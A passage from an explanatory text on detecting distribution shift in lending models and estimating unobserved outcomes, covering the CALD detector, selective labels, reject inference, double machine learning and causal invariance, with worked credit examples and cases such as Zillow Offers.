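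The opposite problem is an alarm about a benign shift. A lender that opens in a new city may get older applicants, for whom its model predicts outcomes as well as it does for everyone else. With enough applications, a two-sample test will almost certainly detect the change. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on four tables about credit, bank marketing and income. MMD raised an alarm for every new batch, although none of the four shifts was harmful by the paper's criterion.

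### Forced disagreement: the CALD method

Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which aims to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, without needing outcomes for the new cases. It works with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. A lender would use it as follows.

1. The lender sets aside an anchor set of 128 past loans with known outcomes. These loans are not among the examples that the model receives with each query.
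2. It draws a batch of 128 other familiar applications and records the model's prediction for each, "repays" or "defaults".
3. It trains the model's decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 small steps with two aims: to predict the anchor outcomes correctly, and to reverse the recorded predictions for the batch. The rest of the network stays fixed.
4. It writes down the model's remaining error on the anchor set, called the anchor loss, and restores the original decoder.
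5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with 50 different familiar batches. The 50 anchor losses form the calibration record.
6. When a new batch arrives, the lender does the same with it. If the anchor loss is lower than the lowest 5% of the calibration record, it raises an alarm.

With two possible outcomes, the training in step 3 minimises

average of −ln q(true outcome) over the anchor set + average of −ln(1 − q(recorded prediction)) over the batch

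where q is the probability that the model currently gives. The first average is the anchor loss.

A low error on the anchor loans is a sign that the new applications are unfamiliar. If the new applications resemble the anchor loans, the decoder can hardly reverse its predictions for one group without spoiling them for the other, so the anchor loss stays high. If they lie elsewhere, the decoder can change its answers there and still fit the anchor loans. Let g_a and g_e be the gradients of the two averages (the directions in which each rises fastest) and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. One step changes the anchor loss by about −η(‖g_a‖² + g_a·g_e). The product g_a·g_e tends to be negative for familiar batches, which slows the fall in the anchor loss, and is close to zero for very unfamiliar ones.

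The false-alarm guarantee uses the same ranking argument as a conformal p-value, with whole batches in place of single cases. With K losses in the calibration record and an alarm level of α, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

With α = 5% and K = 50, this is 7.0%. The lender has to fix the examples, the anchor set and all settings in advance, and the batches have to be independent draws. On six datasets, Nguyen and colleagues found average false-alarm rates of 6.4% to 6.8%, even when the order of the cases made neighbouring batches similar.

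A false-alarm rate of 7% a month is high for a monitor that runs all year. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, a lender could set α = 0.2% and K = 499, which gives at most 0.4% a month. If the calibration batches don't overlap, the lender would need about 64,000 familiar applications. At the researchers' timing of 8.4 seconds a batch for TabPFN on a data-centre chip, calibration would take about 70 minutes.

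### How CALD performed

The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets, half of which were images or texts that other networks had converted into tables of numbers. They called a shift harmful if TabPFN's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a margin that allows for sampling error. Seven shifts met this criterion. On six of them, the better of the two CALD versions raised an alarm for at least 99% of the new batches. On the seventh, which involved heart patients from a different hospital, it did so for 71%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, since a user has to choose a version beforehand. With TabPFN, CALD caught only 19% of batches in one image dataset and 46% in another.

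On four of the seven benign shifts, the better version raised no alarm for at least 92% of batches. MMD, the classifier test and nearest-neighbour distance also detected many of the harmful shifts, but they raised false alarms for nearly all batches on most of the benign ones.

Two of the datasets are financial. One covers Taiwanese credit-card clients, with university graduates as the familiar group and people who attended graduate school as the new one. The other covers a Portuguese bank's sales calls before and after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Two more are used to predict income from American census data, one with a shift from men to women and the other with a shift between states. All four shifts count as benign, so an ideal detector would stay silent 100% of the time.

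| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar to new | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | MMD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 84.7% to 81.9% | 0 | 76 | 0 | 92 |
| Bank sales calls | 90.2% to 85.9% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Income, men to women | 82.0% to 91.4% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| Income, between states | 79.9% to 76.8% | 98 | 42 | 0 | 86 |

The last four columns give the percentage of new batches that raised no alarm. On the two financial datasets, CALD does worse than the best alternative, which for credit-card default is a variant of Mahalanobis distance. The perfect score for the shift from men to women needs careful interpretation because, although the anchor loss completely separated the new batches from the familiar ones, it was higher for the new ones in most runs, and CALD reacts only to low values. None of the financial or income tables had a harmful shift,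 so the study gives no evidence that CALD would detect one in lending.

The definition of harm is a problem for lenders too. On the bank's calls, the error rate rose from 9.8% to 14.1%, a 44% increase, and the shift still counted as benign. A lender might have wanted some of the alarms that were counted as false. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure when the outcome is rare. If applicants' risk of default rises from 4% to 8%, a model that predicts "repays" for everybody loses only 4 points of accuracy while defaults double.

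The theory behind CALD covers fewer cases than the experiments do. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the anchor loss is lower on average for new batches applies only when the shift is very large. When they estimated the theorem's condition on ten datasets, none met it. The conflict between the two training aims weakened as predicted on nine of the ten, so the explanation looks reasonable. But a lender can't rely on the proof for a moderate shift.

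The main results also fall outside the false-alarm guarantee, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset and model using known out-of-distribution batches. A lender that has not yet seen a shift has no such batches. With one fixed learning rate, the average AUROC for telling new batches from familiar ones changed by half a point, but one image dataset lost 23 points with TabICL and another gained 32 with TabPFN. The average also mixes harmful shifts, where a higher AUROC is good, with benign ones, where it means more unwanted alarms.

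Nguyen and colleagues show that any monitor of this kind will raise some unwanted alarms. Accuracy falls only if the shift brings more of the cases that the model gets wrong, but the anchor loss also responds to other changes in the mix. They place concept shift outside CALD's scope because the method uses no new outcomes.

### Early outcomes

Early outcomes can reveal a concept shift long before the final labels arrive. For a loan, the earliest outcome is whether the borrower makes the first payment. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and 2% of borrowers normally miss that payment, it should expect about 20 missed first payments, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If 35 borrowers miss it, the lender has strong evidence of a change within weeks, although it may not know the final default rate for 18 months.

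The lender then has to distinguish a riskier mix of borrowers from higher risk among similar borrowers. Suppose the three risk bands normally miss 1%, 2% and 4.5% of first payments. The overall rate is 2% with the old 50/30/20% mix and 2.35% with the new 40/30/30% mix. If the observed rate is 3.5%, borrowers in at least one band must be missing more first payments than before, which is a concept shift with respect to the bands, whatever the cause. The lender also needs to compare loans of the same age, because a fast-growing lender has many new loans that have not had time to default.

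Early outcomes are a substitute for the label the lender wants, and the link between the two can change. A failed direct debit may cause a missed payment from someone who later repays in full, while a fraudster may make a few payments to get a higher limit. A payment holiday removes the signal. Like final labels, early outcomes exist only for approved applicants, so if the lender has just tightened its approvals, the rate of missed payments may fall even as applicants as a whole become riskier.

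### British banks in the 2020 pandemic

The Bank of England's pandemic survey covered 26 banks holding about 88% of British bank assets, and 35% of them, or about nine, reported harm to their machine-learning models. Bholat and colleagues suggest that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance likely caused the harm, and that firms also had to recalibrate traditional models.

Forbearance also makes early outcomes a less reliable sign of change, because a borrower who has permission to skip a payment isn't recorded as late. The government-guaranteed Bounce Back Loans changed who was borrowing. They drew more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020, and lenders didn't assess creditworthiness, so records of borrowers who had passed a credit check were a poor guide to these borrowers.

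Bholat and colleagues conclude that the pandemic changed both the mix of cases and the statistical relationships in the data. A follow-up article, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, calls for more continuous monitoring and validation instead of static tests. The survey didn't record which monitors the affected banks used or whether any of those monitors gave a warning, so it can't show which kind works best.

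### Zillow's exit from home buying

The American property website Zillow ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought and resold homes. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It also expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. According to Michigan Public (2021), the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so the outcome of most of that quarter's purchases was still unknown.

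Chief executive Rich Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said far exceeded what the company had anticipated. Investors who sued Zillow give a different account, reported in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. They allege that by June 2021 the algorithms had underestimated the rise in prices, so Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its purchasing targets. They say the company then began to pay much more than the algorithms suggested. A federal court order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), summarises the allegation that managers in a programme called "Project Ketchup" raised the calculated offers by as much as 7%.

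By a rough estimate, the policy could have contributed significantly to the write-down. Zillow Offers took in about $387,000 per home sold that quarter, and 7% of that is about $27,000. The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. But 7% is the alleged maximum, and the sources don't give the average increase.

The two accounts are compatible. A model trained when prices were growing more slowly could have underestimated prices in a rising market. This is a concept shift, because the same house now sold for more. Managers could then have overcorrected just before growth slowed. Comparing the houses' sizes and locations with those of earlier purchases would have revealed neither problem.

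The dispute remains open. In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let most of the investors' claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld their right to sue as a group. Zillow Group (2026) has since petitioned the Supreme Court. These rulings concern whether and how the case may proceed and don't establish that the allegations are true.

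A company in Zillow's position could separate the two explanations by recording both the algorithm's price and its actual offer for every home. It could measure the forecast's error by comparing the algorithm's price with the eventual resale price, after subtracting costs and the intended margin. On the day it made each offer, it could also see how far its purchasing policy had moved the offer from the algorithm's price.

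## Estimating outcomes that past decisions left unobserved

If Zillow decided not to buy a house, it could often find out later what the house sold for. Some trading programs can do the same. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) describes a system that tracks the market price of crypto tokens after a trading filter rejects them. A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because there was no loan. Its records show how people behaved under the decisions they received, so it has to estimate how they would have behaved under other decisions.

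### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is what would happen to a given customer under a given decision. Let Y be 1 if a customer defaults and 0 if she repays. A customer who could get a high or a low credit limit has two potential outcomes, Y(high) and Y(low), and the effect of the limit on her is Y(high) − Y(low). If she gets the high limit and defaults, the lender knows that Y(high) = 1 but doesn't know Y(low), and collecting more data can't reveal both of her outcomes.

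Rejected applicants and untried loan terms present the same missing-data problem. For a rejected applicant, the missing outcome is Y(approve), what would have happened if the lender had approved the loan. For a borrower who paid 8% interest, it is Y(12%), what would have happened at 12%. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues point out in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) that many studies treat a loan's amount, duration and interest rate as characteristics of the borrower, like salary, although the lender controls them. A model trained this way may learn that people with five-year loans default more often than people with two-year loans. But shortening loans might not reduce defaults, since the lender may have given the longer ones to people who couldn't afford high monthly payments.

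Anyone who wants to fill in the missing outcomes from past records has to rely on three conditions, which Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, state formally:

1. No unmeasured confounding: among customers with the same recorded fields, those who received different decisions have the same potential outcomes on average. This fails if a loan officer approves people partly because of something that isn't in the file.
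2. Overlap: each kind of customer had a real chance of receiving each decision under comparison.
3. Consistency: each recorded decision means one thing. "Approved" doesn't if some of the loans cost 6% and others 20%.

### Familiar applicants and untried decisions

Suppose a lender has always declined applicants with credit scores below 600, and its files hold 30,000 such applications. Any distance score calibrated on all applications will rate a new applicant with a credit score of 580 as ordinary. But the lender has never seen anyone like him repay or default, so its data cover the decision to decline him but not the decision to approve him. If the lender lowers its cutoff to 570, its model will have to extrapolate even though no new kind of person has applied.

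Credit limits work the same way. If only customers earning over 4,000 a month have ever had a limit of 10,000, a customer who earns 2,500 may be a familiar case for a limit of 2,000 but an unfamiliar one for a limit of 10,000.

A system can check for this by training a second model to estimate, from the recorded fields, the probability that past policy would have given this customer the decision being considered. This probability is called the propensity score. If it is close to zero, say below 1%, the system should treat the case as unfamiliar for that decision, even if an input detector does not flag it.

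### Selective labels

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 6,000, and 300 of those default. The default rate among approved applicants is 5%. The lender wants to know what the rate would be if it approved everyone.

If all 4,000 rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would be 300/10,000, or 3%. If all of them would have defaulted, it would be 4,300/10,000, or 43%. The lender can't narrow this range from its records without further assumptions. The range is 40 percentage points wide because the lender rejected 40% of applicants, so a hundred times as many applications would leave the width unchanged if the lender rejected the same share.

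Real lenders can face wider ranges. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 loan applications that LendingClub, an American online lender, received in 2012. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them and issued loans for the other 53,367, of which 8,644 defaulted. Depending on how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for the whole pool could be anything from 2.2% to 88.6%.

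Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, describe a common response, the "known good-bad" approach, in which the lender trains and tests its model on approved applicants as if they were the whole population. The lender in the example would plan for a 5% default rate. They warn that these test results can be highly misleading, especially for comparisons between groups of people.

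### Approving some applicants at random

The lender can narrow the range by approving a few of the people it would normally reject. Suppose it lends to 200 of the 4,000, chosen at random, and 40 default. At that 20% rate, about 800 of the 4,000 would have defaulted, and the estimate for the whole pool is (300 + 800)/10,000, or 11%.

The 20% estimate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 14.5% to 25.5% for rejected applicants. They make up 40% of the pool, so the range for the whole pool is 11% plus or minus 2.2 points, or about 8.8% to 13.2%. That range is 4.4 points wide, compared with 40 points without the 200 loans.

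The choice has to be random. If a manager picks the 200 most promising files, the 20% describes only applicants like those.

If each default costs the lender 2,000 and each repaid loan earns 200, the experiment loses 80,000 on defaults and earns 32,000 on repaid loans, for a net cost of 48,000. Halving the width of the range would take about 800 loans and cost four times as much.

The test loans can also harm borrowers. A default can damage someone's credit record for years, and this lender expects many of these loans to default. However, 160 of the 200 people repaid loans they would not otherwise have got, and without such a test the lender would keep rejecting people like them. The people who default get little of this benefit.

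A lender can reduce the harm by making the test loans small and by excluding applicants who clearly can't afford the repayments, which the law may require. But both precautions limit what the lender learns. If 1,000 of the 4,000 rejected applicants are ineligible and the 20% default rate applies only to the other 3,000, the default rate for the whole pool is between 9% and 19%, before allowing for chance. Small loans also provide limited evidence about larger ones, because repaying a 500 loan is a different potential outcome from repaying a 5,000 loan.

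*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a real experiment of this kind, in which Monedo, an online lender, made 1,967 small loans in Spain to randomly chosen applicants. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on about 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans that Monedo approved in the usual way. Roughly 1,300 people therefore fell behind on loans that Monedo granted without using its scoring model, although the model would have approved some of them too.

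The study's data also include 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. Even if every rejected applicant had gone bad, the combined bad rate would be 58%, well below the 66% in the random sample. The data probably include only some of the rejected applications, since Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, according to the paper. At those acceptance rates, a bad rate of 66% overall would mean that 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have gone bad.

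Differences between loan officers can sometimes replace a deliberate experiment. Kamat describes 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses disagreement between decision-makers this way. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 600, of which 30 default, and the lenient officer approves 700, of which 49 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have, the extra 100 borrowers account for the extra 19 defaults, a rate of 19%. This comparison can't be used to estimate the default rate among applicants whom both officers would reject.

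### Three kinds of reject inference

Lenders that don't want to run an experiment often use reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid. To see how the methods differ, divide the 10,000 applicants into two groups by their recorded fields:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 6,000 | 5,400 | 162 (3%) |
| Higher risk | 4,000 | 600 | 138 (23%) |

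Reweighting makes each approved borrower stand for similar people whom the lender rejected. The weight is usually 1 divided by the probability of approval. The lender approved 90% of the lower-risk group, so each approved borrower in that group counts as 1.11 people. It approved 15% of the higher-risk group, so each one there counts as 6.67. The weighted number of defaults is 162 × 1.11 + 138 × 6.67 = 1,100, or 11% of the pool. This equals the estimate from the random approvals, at no extra cost.

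The calculation assumes overlap and no unmeasured confounding. Suppose loan officers interviewed the higher-risk applicants and approved the 600 most reliable ones. If the other 3,400 would default at 33%, the true rate for the pool would be 14.4%, but reweighting would still give 11%. If the lender had approved nobody in the higher-risk group, there would be no borrowers in it to reweight.

If both conditions hold, there may also be little to correct. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a logistic regression doesn't need reweighting when approval depends only on recorded fields. In that case the lender's policy has produced only a covariate shift.

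In self-labelling, a lender trains a model on approved borrowers, uses it to label rejected applicants as "repaid" or "defaulted", adds them to the training data and trains again. This assumes the first model correctly labels applicants whose repayment was never observed. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, explain that the standard version needs labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. The lender's screening makes the two distributions differ, and errors in early labels carry over into later rounds.

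In the example, the model gives each of the 3,400 rejected higher-risk applicants a 23% chance of default. If the lender labels everyone below 50% as "repaid", the higher-risk group appears to have 138 defaults among 4,000 people, or 3.5%, and looks nearly as safe as the lower-risk group. If the cutoff is 20%, all 3,400 are labelled as defaults and the group's rate jumps to 88%. A variant called parcelling labels a random 23% of the rejected applicants as defaults, or more if an analyst believes that rejected applicants are riskier. This avoids the absurd results, but it only reproduces the default rate that the analyst supplied.

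Confident extrapolation labels a rejected applicant only if the applicant resembles approved borrowers and the model predicts the outcome with high confidence. It assumes that people with similar recorded data repay similarly and that the model's most confident predictions are correct. It is more cautious than labelling every rejected applicant, but it leaves those least like approved borrowers unlabelled, so it adds little information about the people for whom the lender has the least evidence.

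### Tests on randomly approved loans

In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues developed a version of confident extrapolation and tested it on the 1,967 randomly approved loans. The method first uses an isolation forest, which measures how many random splits it takes to separate a case from the rest, to compare rejected applicants with accepted borrowers. It discards the least similar applicants, because their labels would be unreliable, and the most similar, because their labels would add little. A logistic regression then labels the applicants with the most extreme predictions. The method can add proportionally more "bad" labels than "good" ones because rejected applicants are riskier on average. Finally, it trains a tree ensemble on the enlarged dataset.

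The 2024 study used the same loans and added a rule for stopping before the added labels made the model worse. It compared ten ways of training a model, including these seven:

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Label by a risk cutoff | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 80.4% | 24.0% |
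| Heckman model | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Both columns are measured on the randomly approved loans. AUROC measures how well the risk score separates bad borrowers from good ones. The last column averages over policies that accept the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

Compared with ignoring rejected applicants, the best method avoids about 18 bad loans per 1,000 accepted, and reweighting avoids about four. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad does far more harm than leaving them out, even though most of their loans probably would have gone bad.

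The Heckman model estimates approval and default together and allows for hidden factors that affect both. Kozodoi and colleagues also tested it in a simulation in which they replaced some automatic approvals using a hidden field. It beat their own method once overrides affected more than 20% of applications. It did very poorly with few overrides, so a lender needs to know how often its staff override automatic decisions before it chooses a method.

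Other lenders may gain less. In the simulations, where only 30% of applicants were good risks, the method helped when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. All the real-data results come from one lender, and its customers defaulted far more often than a typical bank's.

The experiments give stronger evidence about how to test a model than about how to train one. In the 2019 study, Kozodoi and colleagues ranked 28 versions of self-labelling twice, by AUROC on accepted borrowers and by AUROC on the random loans. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009. A lender that used its own accepted borrowers to pick the best version would have done no better than a lender that picked one at random.

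The 2024 paper proposes including rejected applicants in the test. The method assigns each one a random outcome, using the default probability from an existing scoring model, then measures the new model's performance and averages the results over many repetitions. On the real data, this reduced the typical error in the predicted bad rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. A profit calculation assumed an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money on each default. Better testing was worth $29.27 a loan because it led to a better choice of acceptance rate, while better training was worth $2.97.

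### CI-EX: a test without rejected applicants' outcomes

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, propose another form of confident extrapolation, called CI-EX. In each round, it fits one isolation forest to borrowers labelled as having repaid and another to those labelled as having defaulted. It gives a rejected applicant one of these labels only if the forest for that label classes him as normal and a classifier's prediction for him is among its most confident. Each round adds at most 1,000 applicants, and then the method refits the models.

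They tested it on LendingClub applications from 2009 to 2012 and on 307,507 approved applications to the lender Home Credit, some of which they treated as rejected. The LendingClub files have 151 fields for accepted borrowers but only nine for rejected applicants, so the researchers filled the gaps with values from similar accepted borrowers. This may make the two groups look more alike than they are. *Hidden Tails* notes that even fields that appear in both files can differ. For example, the loan amount for an accepted borrower may already reflect a reduction by the credit department.

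On accepted LendingClub borrowers, the model that ignored rejected applicants had the highest AUROC in most years, with CI-EX often within 1% of it. CI-EX did better on a measure called kickout, which Kozodoi and colleagues introduced in 2019 for lenders without randomly approved loans. Kickout looks at the known borrowers whom a model would have accepted before reject inference but drops afterwards:

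kickout = (K_B/p − K_G/(1 − p)) / (S_B/p)

K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good borrowers the new model drops, S_B is the number of bad borrowers the old model accepted, and p is the share of bad borrowers among those accepted. Suppose the old model accepts 1,000 people, 100 of them bad, and the new one drops 30 bad and 90 good borrowers. Kickout is then (30/0.1 − 90/0.9)/(100/0.1) = (300 − 100)/1,000 = 0.2. Dropping people at random would give about zero.

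In the 2019 study, kickout had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on the random loans, much higher than the correlation for AUROC on accepted borrowers. But kickout doesn't measure how the applicants who replace the removed borrowers perform. In this example, the new model replaces 120 borrowers with previously rejected applicants. If more than 30 of those applicants default, the lender ends up with more defaults than before, despite the positive kickout score.

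CI-EX had the highest average kickout in most of the LendingClub years. Part of this advantage may come from Ribeiro and Raimundo giving kickout a large weight when they chose which round's model to use. The Home Credit data contain the real outcomes of the applicants treated as rejected, but the reported measures don't use those outcomes, so the study can't show whether CI-EX labelled rejected applicants correctly.

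*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and saw 169 of those default. It argues that the data do not identify the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall (the share of actual defaulters that the model catches) collapses.

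### Confounding in credit limits

A confounder is something that influences both the decision and the outcome. Credit limits are a clear case, because lenders give high limits to people they already expect to repay. Suppose the true default rates are as follows:

| Customer | Low limit | High limit | Effect of high limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1% | 2% | +1 point |
| Risky | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

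A high limit makes default more likely for everyone. But 90% of high limits go to safe customers, and only 10% of low limits do. The default rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0% among customers with high limits and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1% among those with low limits. From these rates alone, a high limit appears to reduce default by 6.1 percentage points.

An automated system that chose limits from the raw rates would raise everybody's limit and increase defaults. If equal numbers of customers have high and low limits, so that half of all customers are safe, moving everyone from a low limit to a high one would raise the default rate from 5.5% to 7%.

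Comparing customers within each risk group gives the right answer here, but it requires enough customers in each group with the limit that is less common there. With 1,000 customers at each limit, only 100 safe customers have a low limit, and on average one of them defaults. One more default would double that group's rate and make the effect of a high limit appear to be zero.

### Double machine learning

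Real files have dozens of fields instead of two risk groups, so a lender can't compare customers group by group. Double machine learning uses prediction models to remove the influence of the recorded fields from both the limit and the outcome. Let D be 1 for a high limit and 0 for a low one, and let X be the fields recorded before the lender set the limit. The basic version works as follows:

1. Divide the customers at random into, say, five parts.
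2. Using four of the parts, train one model to predict default from X, without the limit, and another to predict the limit from X.
3. Apply both models to the fifth part. Repeat until every customer has predictions from models that did not train on her record. This is called cross-fitting.
4. For each customer, subtract the predicted limit from the actual limit to get r_D, and the predicted default probability from the actual outcome to get r_Y.
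5. Estimate the effect as the sum of r_D × r_Y over all customers, divided by the sum of r_D².

In the example, safe customers have a 90% chance of a high limit and an average default rate of 1.9%. Those with a high limit have r_D = 0.1 and an average r_Y of 0.1 points, while those with a low limit have r_D = −0.9 and an average r_Y of −0.9 points. Dividing r_Y by r_D gives an effect of 1 point in both cases. The same calculation gives 2 points for risky customers, and the formula in step 5 gives 1.5 points overall, which is the correct average.

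Subtracting both predictions makes the estimate less sensitive to model errors, because small errors affect it mainly through products of two errors, which are much smaller (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Cross-fitting matters because a flexible model can partly memorise the customers it trained on, which would make their leftover differences too small. *Credit Ratings* (2024) uses this approach to estimate how credit ratings affect companies' use of debt.

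The method still needs overlap between customers with high and low limits. If every safe customer had a high limit, r_D would be zero for all of them and they would drop out of both sums. The formula would return 2 points without any warning that the result applies only to risky customers. A lender should check the predicted limits before trusting the result, and leave out customers for whom one of the limits was practically impossible.

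Weckstein and colleagues used simulations to test a related family of methods, doubly robust estimators. These also combine a model of the decision with a model of the outcome, and with enough data their estimates are right if either model is right. When the confounding was complicated, 95% confidence intervals based on standard regressions and on ensembles built around them contained the true effect in only 25% to 50% of runs. With tabular foundation models, the figure was 90% to 91%. Cross-fitting mattered in small samples. Without it, one foundation model's intervals contained the true effect in only 66% of runs with 200 people, even in the simple scenario.

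Those simulations were designed to have no unmeasured confounding. Suppose instead that loan officers judge from a conversation whether a customer is safe, and nothing in the file reflects that judgement. The models in step 2 then cannot account for it, and double machine learning returns the raw difference of −6.1 points. Data on more customers would make the lender more confident in this wrong estimate without correcting it.

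*Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) notes that assumptions of this kind generally can't be tested with observational data. The method can handle many fields, which makes it more plausible that the analyst has included every important confounder. The lender can help by recording why an officer overrode the system. It should also keep information from after the limit was set, such as the customer's current balance, out of X, because the limit affects the balance and adjusting for the balance could hide part of the effect.

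Setting limits at random for some customers removes the problem. The lender would need about 4,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.5% to 7%. It could restrict the trial to limits it already considers affordable for each customer, though the result would then apply only to that range.

### Loan terms and prices

Estimating demand for loans raises the same difficulty. A lender that sets prices wants to know the bid-response function, which is the chance that an applicant accepts a loan at each interest rate. *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (2023) investigates how selection bias affects attempts to identify this function. For example, people with few other options may receive high rates and accept them anyway. A model that lacks data on those options may predict that high rates deter almost no one, and so recommend high rates for customers who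 would go elsewhere.

Majumdar and colleagues study loan terms in four widely used lending datasets. They separate the applicant's characteristics from the terms the lender chose, and model how the two influence each other and repayment. They then ask what amount, duration or interest rate an applicant would have received if, for example, her gender had been different, and whether she would have repaid under those terms. They find possible disparities in loan terms that also affect repayment.

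This estimates what would have happened to a particular borrower, not just the average effect. It also assumes no hidden confounders. If a bank offers shorter loans to people whose jobs seem insecure, and the data don't record job security, the model may attribute defaults caused by job insecurity to the length of the loan.

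## Using causal structure to predict under changed conditions

Causal reasoning can also help when conditions change but the lender's decisions stay the same. During a payment holiday, for example, borrowers may skip instalments without getting a late-payment mark on their records. A default model that uses those marks will keep producing probabilities, and the lender has to work out which of them still hold.

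### Causal graphs and invariance

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For an invented lender, it might be

debt burden → default → late-payment mark ← payment holiday

"Default" here means the financial trouble that ends in default. The mark usually appears first, but it is a symptom of that trouble, not a cause.

Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes and chance set its value. The holiday changes the mechanism behind the marks. If it doesn't change the mechanism behind default, borrowers with a given debt burden will default as often as before. More generally, the probability of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under any shift that doesn't change the outcome's own mechanism. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) explains that a predictor built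 on the direct causes therefore has the lowest worst-case error when the other variables may change in any way. Another predictor may do better when the change is mild.

### The payment holiday in numbers

Suppose 10% of borrowers will default. In normal times a mark appears for 80% of them and for 10% of the rest. The holiday cuts both rates to a quarter, 20% and 2.5%. Among 10,000 borrowers:

| | Normal times | During the holiday |
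|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters with a mark | 800 | 200 |
| Other borrowers with a mark | 900 | 225 |
| Future defaulters without a mark | 200 | 800 |
| Other borrowers without a mark | 8,100 | 8,775 |
| Default risk given a mark | 47% | 47% |
| Default risk given no mark | 2.4% | 8.4% |

A marked borrower is as likely to default as before, because both rates fell in the same proportion. A clean record is now much weaker evidence that a borrower will repay, since 600 more future defaulters have one. A model trained before the holiday still gives unmarked borrowers a 2.4% risk, which is now too low.

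Now suppose half the borrowers have heavy debts and default at 16%, while the other half have light debts and default at 4%. Whether a mark appears depends only on whether the borrower is heading for default. The lender could use its old model, which combines debt and marks, or a model that uses only debt, the direct cause:

| Borrower | Share during the holiday | Old model | Debt-only model | Actual risk |
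|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt, no mark | 47% | 4.1% | 16% | 13.5% |
| Light debt, no mark | 48% | 0.9% | 4% | 3.3% |
| Heavy debt, mark | 3% | 60% | 16% | 60% |
| Light debt, mark | 2% | 25% | 4% | 25% |

The debt-only model is more accurate than the old model for about 96% of borrowers but badly wrong for the few with a mark. If the lender offers more credit to anyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it would approve the heavily indebted borrowers without a mark under the old model but not under the debt-only model. But the old model has the lower average squared error, because the debt-only model's errors on marked borrowers are so large. The debt-only model has the lower log loss, which penalizes overconfident predictions more heavily.

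The lender may be able to do better than either. It can see immediately that the share of borrowers with a mark has fallen from 17% to 4.25%. If it knows that both marking rates fell to a quarter, it can recalculate the risks and get the last column without waiting for outcomes. If it knows only the total, and still expects 10% to default, the average risk could be anywhere from 6.0% to 10.4% for an unmarked borrower and from zero to 100% for a marked one. The first range is still useful, because even its low end is well above 2.4%.

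### What the argument assumes

The payment holiday must not change what causes borrowers to default. It would do so if the break let some borrowers recover financially, or if the interest that built up meanwhile left others unable to repay.

The lender must also have recorded all the direct causes of default. Suppose the lender doesn't record job security, and heavily indebted borrowers default at a rate of 10% if their jobs are secure and 30% if not. If 70% of these borrowers have secure jobs, the lender sees a default rate of 16% for the group. If a recession reduces that share to 40%, the rate rises to 22%, although debt and job security affect default exactly as before.

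Job security is a hidden confounder if it influences both how much people borrow and whether they default. A change in borrowing alone can then alter the relation between debt and default. For example, if a tax break leads more people in secure jobs to borrow heavily, the default rate among heavy borrowers falls.

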